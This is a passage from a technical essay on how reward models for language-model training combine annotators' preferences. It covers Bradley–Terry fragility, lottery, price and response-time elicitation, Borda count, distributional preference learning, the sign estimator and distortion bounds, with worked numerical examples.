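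This happens because the formula is steep near 0 and 1. Around 50%, a change of one percentage point changes the gap in scores by 0.04. Around 99%, it changes the gap by about 1. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that a small change in one probability can change the prediction by any multiple of that change, however large, if the probabilities are extreme enough. Their proof covers any model in which the probability of a choice rises smoothly and symmetrically from 0 to 1 with the gap in scores, so replacing the Bradley–Terry model with another of this kind wouldn't help.

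The problem arises when two strong preferences nearly cancel, as A's and B's leads over C do here. If almost everyone instead prefers A to C and C to B, the model predicts a near-certain win for A over B, and small errors hardly change that prediction. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that a small error more than doubles for about 7% of all possible pairs of probabilities and grows more than tenfold for about 0.3%. Real data aren't spread evenly across these pairs, and comparisons about safety, on which annotators may agree almost unanimously, could quite often fall where small errors are amplified.

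To test whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli built datasets of preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal was preferred to a second 99% of the time, while the share preferring the second to the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on each dataset and asked for its preferences 200 times. The model's probability of preferring one animal to another swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But the formula doesn't predict where some of these swings occurred, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such jumps happen than that the formula explains them.

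They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest preferences, as a cap does. If no answer's lead over C can exceed 4, the three predictions in the table become 50%, 53% and 53%. The model is now stable, but if the true share was 99%, it has lost most of A's real advantage over B.

A preference model can be made more stable without a cap. Xu and Kankanhalli show that asking annotators to rank three or more answers at once makes the model less sensitive, though it costs more. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers of similar quality, where the formula is less steep. In the example, asking annotators to compare A with B directly would show which they prefer.

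### What a gamble can measure

A choice between lotteries can separate the spelling error from the medical one, which comparisons between definite answers can't do. This method, called the standard gamble, gave the traveller a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok. Health researchers use it to value illnesses on a scale from death to full health.

Suppose an annotator ranks three answers to a medical question. The best is accurate and well written, the middle one is accurate but has a spelling error, and the worst is dangerously wrong. We assign the best answer a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. We then ask her to choose between getting the middle answer for certain and a gamble that gives the best answer with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise.

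1. At $q = 0.9$ she keeps the misspelt answer, since a 10% chance of danger is far too high a price for correct spelling.
2. At $q = 0.99$ and $q = 0.999$ she still keeps it.
3. At $q = 0.9999$ she can't decide.

The misspelt answer therefore has a utility of 0.9999. Correcting the spelling is worth 0.0001 to her and removing the danger is worth 0.9999, about 10,000 times as much. The Bradley–Terry model would have scored the two improvements about equally.

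That ratio is less precise than it looks. If she had stopped at 0.999, the ratio would have been about 1,000. The estimate therefore depends on her telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, and people often misjudge small probabilities. Her answer also depends on her taste for risk. As with the two travellers, the method can't show whether she cares more than another annotator does. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices only as an idea for future work on chatbots.

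### Ratings and prices

Asking people for a number would be simpler than inferring intensity from their choices, but Whitfill and Slocum note that an answer rated 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as one rated 1. A rating scale also has a built-in cap. Someone who gives 100 out of 100 to a clear explanation of compound interest can't give a higher score to an answer that saves her life.

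Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected over 25,000 prices. The annotators reported that giving a price took only about 6 to 10% longer than making a plain comparison. In one case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just an error code, and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the improvement was worth 0.13.

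A language model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons, so the prices contained information that the comparisons lacked. Very large prices were also rarer than the Bradley–Terry model implies, which gives some support to limiting extreme scores, though data from five annotators is weak evidence for a general rule. On a set of real conversations, the model trained on prices did better on comparisons that annotators considered important but worse on those mainly about style.

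Prices are a flawed measure of need because they also depend on wealth. A student who depends on a Pell Grant may offer less for good advice about it than a rich user offers for a better wine recommendation. The annotators in the study also never had to pay the prices they stated.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this tendency to infer how strong people's preferences are. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

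In this model, an annotator builds up noisy evidence about two options. Her running total starts at zero and drifts towards one option at a rate $v$, the difference in utility between them. She chooses when the total reaches $b$ on one side or $-b$ on the other, so $b$ measures how cautious she is. The probability that she chooses the first option is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with $2bv$ as the gap. Choices therefore reveal only the product of caution, $b$, and intensity, $v$. Take a hasty annotator with $b = 1$ and $v = 2$, and a careful one with $b = 2$ and $v = 1$. Both choose the first option 98% of the time. But under the model, the hasty one takes 0.48 units of time on average and the careful one 1.93. So someone with a mild preference may choose consistently because they are careful, and response times would distinguish them from someone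 hasty with a stronger preference.

Echenique and colleagues prove that response times can recover the average utility difference in a pool of anonymous people who disagree, even if each person makes only one choice. Their method counts each choice as +1 or −1, weights it by a function of its response time, and averages the results. If $b$ is known, the estimate is right on average for any mix of preferences. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the response times when it is unknown but the same for everyone. The resulting estimate of the average utility difference converges on the true value as the data grow.

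The assumption that everyone is equally cautious rules out the pair of annotators above. The paper proves that if caution varies, the estimate of $b$ settles on the lowest value in the pool, so the method treats everyone as if they were as hasty as the hastiest annotator. Grouping people with similar caution would help, provided something observable, such as the type of task, separates the groups.

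Very quick choices are a further risk because their weight is roughly $b/t$, where $t$ is the response time. The paper's simulations use $b = 1.25$, which gives a choice that takes 1 unit of time a weight of about 0.47 and one that takes 0.01 units a weight of about 124. Choices that quick almost never happen in the model, so the large weights do no harm there. But a real annotator who clicks without reading could count as much as roughly 260 people who thought about their choice. In an extension that allows for reading time, the method subtracts a constant from each response time and discards any responses that are still too short. In effect, this caps apparent intensity, which is sensible because an instant click is poor evidence of a strong preference.

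In the simulations, the new method's error kept falling as more data was added. The error from using choices alone stopped shrinking at some point, because pooling people who disagree distorts the average. The real-data test used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the new method reached about 0.998 and choices alone reached about 0.993 to 0.994.

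That is a small improvement on a task where the old method already did well. The test compared only the relative importance of amount and delay, because the unknown $b$ left the overall scale undetermined, so it doesn't show that response times reveal how strongly people feel. Nobody has tried the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, where a long answer takes longer to read regardless of what the annotator thinks of it. Echenique and colleagues report that standard datasets don't record response times, although recording them would cost very little.

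### Answers with no preference behind them

All of these methods assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often false. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the three-stage training described earlier.) They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

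In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator rated the same reply, an offer to help after the user wrote "Hello", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of harmful requests, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

Such cases extend beyond a few careless people. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of PRISM pairs and 36% of PluriHarms pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that 25 reflected no preference at all and 14 reflected one made up on the spot. These labels are judgments, and the 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so we can't use them to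 estimate how common empty answers are overall.

The inconsistency also affects group decisions. Removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that the errors don't cancel out. But part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

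A defender of standard practice can reply that the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for inconsistency, because it treats an annotator who chooses A 75% of the time as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people who weigh real considerations differently on different days, but not for someone who has no view about "Hello" or someone whose answer depends on the wording. They argue that neither of these patterns is noise around a fixed preference.

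Even when people have a preference, training and question wording can change how they express it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a driving game with set points for coins, moves and reaching the goal. Training people to judge by a particular rule changed the preferences they expressed, and rewording the question also did so in some settings, although the points stayed the same. A developer who trains annotators to be more consistent could therefore raise the intensity that a model infers without anybody caring more.

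### What a cap can correct

A cap helps when a score is large because of noise. Estimates are probably too high when they come from five unanimous comparisons, a share of 99.99% that should have been 99%, or a click made too quickly for anyone to have read the answers, so lowering them will usually make them more accurate. The best cap for this purpose loosens as evidence accumulates, as regularisation does.

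Even when a model measures annotators' consistency accurately, a cap can't correct for consistency being a poor measure of importance. Suppose that 99.9% of annotators choose the answer with correct spelling, and 99% choose the safe medical advice because a few don't notice the danger. The model infers gaps of 6.9 and 4.6, so spelling appears to matter more. A cap at 3 makes the gaps equal, which is less wrong but hides the fact that the data never showed which mattered more. If the danger is harder to spot and only 80% choose the safe advice, its gap is 1.4. Spelling still counts for more than twice as much after the cap, because a cap can't raise an estimate that is too low.

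A cap also can't fix ratings that don't reflect a preference. Limiting ratings to 60 would turn the annotator's 10, 50 and 100 for "Hello" into 10, 50 and 60, and lower the average from 53 to 40, but neither average describes anything she wants. Asking her the same question twice would have exposed the problem, and asking what she would pay or risk for the safe medical advice would have shown that she cares more about it than about the spelling.

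## How standard training already discounts strong preferences

When annotators disagree, fitting one set of scores to all of them limits how much a strong preference can count, even if nobody chose to limit it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to hear about Pell Grants. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gets slightly better answers, while low-income students lose advice they need about paying for college.

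Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 from an answer that covers the grants, while the other 20% gain 20. That answer is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average, compared with 0 for one that omits them. If every student chooses the answer she prefers, the answer covering the grants wins 20% of the comparisons, and the model scores it 1.39 below the other. Raising the low-income students' gain from 20 to 2,000 wouldn't change the score, because they already choose that answer every time.

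Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Income is hidden context in this example. An annotator's mood and the standard she was told to judge by can be hidden context too.

### Fitting scores as a vote

With two answers, the fit simply follows the majority. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks them by the voting rule known as Borda count. If $P(a \text{ over } b)$ is the share of annotators who choose $a$ over $b$, then

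$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ over } b).$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the Bradley–Terry model fits as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the one in the data:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}.$$

The right-hand side rises with $s_a$, so an answer with a higher Borda count than another must also have a higher score. The equation appeared in work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo before the Bradley–Terry model got its name. The link to voting also means that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

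The proof assumes that developers know the win rate for every pair of answers and can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of comparisons and have to generalise from it, so they follow Borda count only approximately.

Borda count can go against an intense majority as well as an intense minority. Suppose annotators choose among three answers, A, B and C, and again always pick the one they prefer.

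| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to 40% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of annotators prefer it to either alternative. B still gets the highest score, because every annotator prefers it to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that there are cases where the majority prefers the answer with higher average utility in every pair, yet the fitted scores still rank the answers in the wrong order. Halpern and colleagues repeat a classic complaint about Borda count, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

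Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model, and discard the size of the majority as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A then comes first, with two wins to B's one. The Pell Grants still lose, and the data no longer show that a fifth of the students wanted them.

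### The S-shaped curve

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe Borda count in a way that shows what happens to each person's utilities. For each person $i$, let $F_i$ turn a utility into a percentile, the share of all the answers that she values less, counting ties as half. Then

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } i \text{ of } F_i\big(u_i(a)\big),$$

whereas average utility is just the average of $u_i(a)$. So the fit first replaces everyone's utilities with percentiles and then averages those.

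If a person's utilities for the answers are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is S-shaped. An answer of average value to her is at the 50th percentile. An answer one standard deviation above average is at the 84th, two is at the 98th, and three is at the 99.9th. The first standard deviation adds 34 points and the third adds about 2. An answer ten standard deviations above her average, such as one that saves her life, counts almost exactly as much as one three standard deviations above.

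Using percentiles in place of utilities flattens each person's extremes, as clipping does. It also ignores the scale of each person's utilities, because multiplying them all by 20 leaves every percentile unchanged.

The percentiles depend on which answers are in the pool, so the limit is rather haphazard. If a person's utilities are spread evenly between her worst answer and her best, the curve is a straight line and doesn't discount extremes. If most answers are either useless or excellent for her, the curve is steepest near the ends, where an S-shaped curve would be flat. Near-duplicates also affect the percentiles, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a language model tends to produce many versions of the same answer. If the pool in the table contained four near-identical versions of B, each would have a Borda count of 0.58. A would still have 0.6 and would now come first, although nobody's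 preferences had changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues think discounting extreme preferences harms the low-income students in their example, but they add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of fitting scores can undo this discount in general if people simply choose what they prefer. Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, any such method will sometimes fail to rank answers by average utility.

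Very different populations can produce the same comparison data. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit, and 40% prefer Y to X by 1 unit. X is then better on average by 0.2. If the 40% instead prefer Y by 10 units, Y is better on average by 3.4. Both populations choose X in 60% of comparisons, so any method that uses only this data must rank X and Y the same way for both and be wrong about one of them.

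Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the fit puts the answers in the right order if people's deviations from each answer's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grants answer violates the same-distribution condition because it divides students far more sharply than an answer about, say, essay deadlines would.

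*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more capable reward model will not remove the problem either. In its example, two-thirds of annotators prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To match each majority, the preferred answer would have to score 0.69 higher than the other. No set of scores can do this for all three pairs, because the gaps around a circle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so every two-thirds majority becomes a tie. The scores would be equal even if a third of the annotators cared a hundred times as much as the rest.

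A cruder model that can't tell two of the answers apart avoids this cycle but loses information. Dong and colleagues prove that the error of any such fit has two parts, one from answers the model can't distinguish and one from preferences that no single score can represent. Under mild conditions, as a model learns to make finer distinctions, their lower bound on the first part falls and their lower bound on the second rises. On datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail.

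### Measuring the disagreement

Since comparisons don't determine average utility, Siththaranjan and colleagues try to estimate how much people disagree about each answer. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives every answer a range of possible utilities. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

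$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. In a second version, the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of evenly spaced utilities.

The first test of the method used an artificial problem with known utilities. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average utility still equaled its number. The standard fit closely matched Borda count, which gives the options 0.9 and 0.4 the same score of 0.5, although the average utility of 0.9 is more than twice as high. The new method correctly showed wide disagreement about the options above 0.8.

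Siththaranjan and colleagues then used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were. The reward model's training data doesn't show which standard applied. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated the share of variation in utility that the answers themselves account for. In the first version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. In the second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

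A developer can use the estimated ranges to score answers cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its range, so an answer scored well only if it did well by both standards. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one.

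| Reward model trained on the combined data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of utilities | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that estimate a range had more jailbreaks than the standard model until the scoring became cautious. Cautious scoring is close to the opposite of a cap, because it lets the worst assessment of an answer outweigh all the good ones. That suits harmful requests but may not suit the Pell Grants, where the low assessments come from students who are only mildly bored. The method could alert the company that students disagree about the grants, but the ranges also come from comparisons, so they can't show that one side has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend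 that developers look closely at the answers the method flags, which is probably the best use of it here.

### Intense preferences in noisy choices

The annotators so far have always chosen the option they prefer. If they choose by the Bradley–Terry formula instead, their consistency carries some information about intensity. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example of how little this information can help. A change to a chatbot gives each of 70% of users a gain of 1 and each of the remaining 30% a loss of $M$. The fitted score below is positive if the model rates the changed chatbot higher.

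| Loss $M$ to the 30% | Average utility of the change | Share of choices for it | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

For any $M$ above 2⅓, the change lowers average utility, but the fit still favours it. A user who loses 3 already rejects the change 95% of the time, so a loss of 100 could raise her rejection rate by only 5 percentage points. If more than about 68.4% of users gain 1, the fit favours the change however much the others lose.

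A weighting formula shows how the discount grows with intensity. Suppose answers differ only in caution, and the difference in caution $x$ between two answers follows a standard normal distribution. A person of intensity $t$ gains $tx$ from the more cautious answer, where $t$ is negative for someone who dislikes caution. The model fits a single intensity $s$ to everyone. The logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula is written $\sigma$.

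1. At the best fit, the average of $x\,\sigma(sx)$ over all comparisons equals the average of $x\,\sigma(tx)$ over all comparisons and people.
2. For a standard normal $x$, the average of $x f(x)$ equals the average slope of $f$, a result known as Stein's lemma. The slope of $\sigma(tx)$ is $t\,\sigma'(tx)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve.
3. The fit therefore satisfies

$$s\,w(s) = \text{average over people of } t\,w(t), \qquad w(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(tx)\big].$$

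A person's weight $w(t)$ here is the average steepness of the curve over the comparisons she sees, whereas a plain average would weight everyone equally. People who are often unsure get the most weight. When $t$ is large, a person is unsure only if two answers are almost equally cautious, and her weight is close to $0.4/t$.

| Intensity $t$ | Weight $w(t)$ | Contribution $t\,w(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
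| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

People with the most intense preferences keep some influence even though their weight goes to zero. Their contribution levels off at about 0.4, the same as that of someone who chooses the more cautious answer every time. The newest version of *The Sign Estimator* describes standard training as giving "too little influence" to strong preferences, and the formula supports that description.

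The levelling off amounts to a cap. People with very weak preferences contribute a quarter of their intensity, so a ceiling of 0.4 has the same effect as capping everyone's intensity at about 1.6. Suppose nine people favour caution with intensity 1 and a tenth opposes it with intensity 20. The nine contribute a total of 1.86 and the tenth contributes 0.40, so caution wins. In a plain sum of intensities, the tenth person would win by 20 to 9.

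When answers differ in several ways, caring a lot about one of them reduces a person's influence over the rest. Suppose half the users value accuracy at 2 and flattery at −1, while the other half value accuracy at 0 and flattery at 1. The average values are 1 for accuracy and 0 for flattery. But the first group's preferences are stronger overall, so training gives each of its members a weight of 0.141, compared with 0.207 for each member of the second group. The fitted model then rewards flattery at 0.23 for every 1 it gives to accuracy, because the first group's strong preference for accuracy has reduced its influence over flattery.

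### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a small change to training. The usual procedure fits scores to match the share of people who choose each answer. The new one instead fits scores that put the chosen answer ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the predicted gap. Counting misranked comparisons gives training no smooth slope to follow, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the count that gradually becomes sharper.

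The sign estimator recovers the direction of average preferences if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person above the average by some amount, another is below it by the same amount. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by $m$ on average, and take two people who prefer A by $m+e$ and $m-e$. Their chances of choosing A add up to more than 1 exactly when $m$ is positive. This is true of every such pair, so the majority of choices always agrees with average utility, and a method that follows the majority will rank the answers correctly. In the flattery example, the two groups are symmetric around the average, so the sign estimator correctly gives flattery no reward.

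Symmetry is a demanding condition because it rules out the cases that make caps controversial. In the 70–30 example, a large group gains a little and a small group loses a lot. The change still gets 52.6% of choices when $M$ is 3, so the sign estimator favours it too. The method would fail the low-income students for the same reason, since it removes a distortion from standard training without measuring how much anyone has at stake.

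The main test used 200 simulated people. Each was a language model that was given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and then gave its probability of choosing each answer in thousands of comparisons. The true average preference was a direction in a 2,880-dimensional space. The direction learned by standard training was 63 degrees away from it, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees away. An angle of 90 degrees would mean no relation. The learned scores disagreed with true average utility on about 12% of comparisons under standard training and about 8% under the sign estimator. When the simulated people's deviations from the average were 12 times as variable, the figures were 18% and 11%.

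Those gains are substantial, but they depend on the simulation. Its "true" utilities were calculated from the language model's stated probabilities using the logistic formula, which requires assuming that consistency measures intensity. The newest version of the paper adds tests on real human feedback, where the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method. Predicting people's choices better is useful, but it isn't direct evidence about average utility, which nobody observed.

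### How much the discount can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a system can lose by learning from comparisons alone. They measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the system achieves. A distortion of 5 means the system might deliver only a fifth of the best possible average utility.

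They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale, and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the utility difference multiplied by a constant $k$, the same for everyone. So $k$ is the strongest preference anyone can have, measured in the units of the scores. They also allow unlimited data. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

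$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many options. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose choices hide the best option completely. Take $k = 10$. About 4.8% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few who love A choose it practically every time, and the rest lean very slightly against it, so A wins exactly half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. A's average utility is 0.048 and every other option's is about 0.0095, but all the data look like coin tosses. With many options, a system will almost certainly miss A and deliver a fifth of the utility it could have had.

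The factor of 5 comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which converts differences in utility into probabilities. The curve is steepest near zero, and its average slope from 0 to 10 is a fifth of its slope there. Mild preferences therefore count five times as much, per unit of utility, as the strongest ones.

Differences within the population are easier to detect if each person makes two comparisons. In this example, someone asked to compare A with two different options would choose A both times with a probability of 26.2%, instead of 25%, and a large enough dataset would reveal the difference. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) find in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that comparing three or more answers at once also makes it possible to identify differing preferences. Echenique and colleagues use response times for this purpose. All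 these methods need information that a pool of anonymous one-off choices lacks, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* likewise concludes that training a system on average utility requires more information about the annotators.

Standard training can do worse than the best possible method. Gölz and colleagues prove that if nothing limits how far training moves the system from the original model, Borda count's distortion is at most $D(k)^2$.

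| Strongest possible preference $k$ | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 |

The true figure for Borda count is lower than the one in the last column, but it is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large. Both columns grow without limit as $k$ rises, so the guarantees depend on the assumption that nobody's preferences exceed some maximum strength.

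In practice, developers limit how far training can move a system, and the worst case is then much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, which we can illustrate with numbers, again using $k = 10$. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Three people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. C appears in the data 10,000 times as often as A or B, so A and B almost always face C, and almost always lose. B wins slightly more often than A, at 0.035% compared with 0.027%, because the three people who value it choose it every time. B therefore gets the higher score.

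If the original model hardly ever produces C, and the limit on training keeps that from changing much, the system has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, whose average utility is about 300 times lower. This time the fit has favoured an intense minority. Nearly everyone mildly prefers A to B, but that preference barely affects the results of comparisons with C. The curve discounts any difference that falls on its flat part, whether or not it comes from the people who care most.

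The example is contrived, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether anything as bad can happen when the compared answers come from the original model itself. But they prove that, in general, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $k$ under such limits. It can be unbounded even for a fixed $k$ if developers pair answers in certain correlated ways.

Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't score answers, avoids this. It looks for a mixture of answers, within the limit on training, that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. The permitted mixture with the highest average utility can't beat it either, so its average utility can't be too far below that maximum. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds $D(k)$, the best guarantee any method can give, regardless of which answers are paired in the data.

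That guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a small group could still do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their system can give people different answers depending on which groups they belong to. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on training permits it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, which means almost nothing is lost.

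They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The system received one simulated comparison per person, and they used held-out ratings to measure how much each group liked what it got. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning was applied to everyone together. Both figures are modest, but little is at stake in a choice of coffee. For the Pell Grants, the same approach would let a chatbot that could identify low-income students tell them about the grants without changing anyone else's answers, so it would not need to weigh the strength of one group's preferences against the other's.

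## Rescaling each person's utilities before adding them

A chatbot can tell some students about Pell Grants and leave the rest alone, but many decisions have to be the same for everybody, and then someone must weigh one person's preferences against another's. Suppose a system has learned each person's utilities for every option. Her choices don't fix the size of her scale, so the system needs a rule for setting it. Rescaling divides each person's utilities by a measure of how large they are, and then adds up the results:

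$$W(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)}{k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the size of person $i$'s utility function.

With only two policies, as in the ten-person example, every measure gives everyone the same gap, so it doesn't matter which we use. With three or more options, the measures give different results, which can differ by a factor of billions when there are very many options.

### Four measures of size

Write $\bar u$ for a person's average utility over all the options, counting each option equally.

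| Method | Size $k$ | What becomes the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range (min-max) | $\max u - \min u$ | The distance from the worst option to the best |
| Mean to best (mean-max) | $\max u - \bar u$ | The distance from a random option to the best |
| Equal variance | $\sqrt{\text{average of } (u(x)-\bar u)^2}$ | The standard deviation |
| Equal mean difference | $\text{average of } \lvert u(x)-u(y)\rvert$ | The average gap between two random options |

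For someone who values four options at 0, 0, 1 and 3, the sizes are 3, 2, 1.22 and 1.25. Her best option therefore beats her worst by 1 under equal range and by 2.45 under equal variance.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, compares all four in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), which draws on joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. They were mainly interested in how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right can combine the theories. This is much like combining the preferences of a group's members, because moral theories also lack a common unit.

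Rescaling never changes a person's ranking of lotteries, whichever measure we choose. It can reduce a reckless person's influence on the group's choice, but she will still prefer the same gambles. If it increases her influence, the group will take those gambles too.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* describes a method for transplant policy that can scale each stakeholder's weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The choice matters only when we combine stakeholders. Suppose one stakeholder cares about a single factor and another cares equally about two. The first has weights of 1 and 0 under either rule, while the second has 0.5 and 0.5 if the weights add up to 1, and 0.71 and 0.71 if their squares do. Averaging the lists would give the second stakeholder 41% more influence under the squares rule.

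### Equal range and equal variance

Equal range has the most defenders. Peitler and Schlag's proof supports it, and Dhillon and Mertens (1999) had already shown in *Relative Utilitarianism* that equal range is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. They accept that the group's ranking of two options will depend on which other options are included. To find evidence that one person prefers tea to coffee more strongly than another does, we have to look at how each of them compares tea and coffee with other things. Armstrong notes that every rescaling method shares this dependence, so it is not a reason to choose a different rescaling method over equal range.

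Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a shorter argument for equal weights. They add one condition to Harsanyi's premises: if two people have opposed preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent. Harsanyi's theorem already makes the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. For the group to be indifferent in such a case, one person's gain times her weight must equal the other's loss times his. The gain and loss are the same size, so the weights must be equal.

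Karni and Weymark's conclusion depends on how they measure strength. They use the 0-to-1 scale, on which the gap between two options is the chance of their best outcome that a person would give up to get the better option instead of the worse one. The traveller, for instance, would give up a 75% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) to have Bangkok instead of Amsterdam. If Karni and Weymark had measured strength in standard deviations, the same proof would have led to equal variance. They call their measure a normative judgment that society should treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, whether or not they are, and they admit that their arguments for it are contentious.

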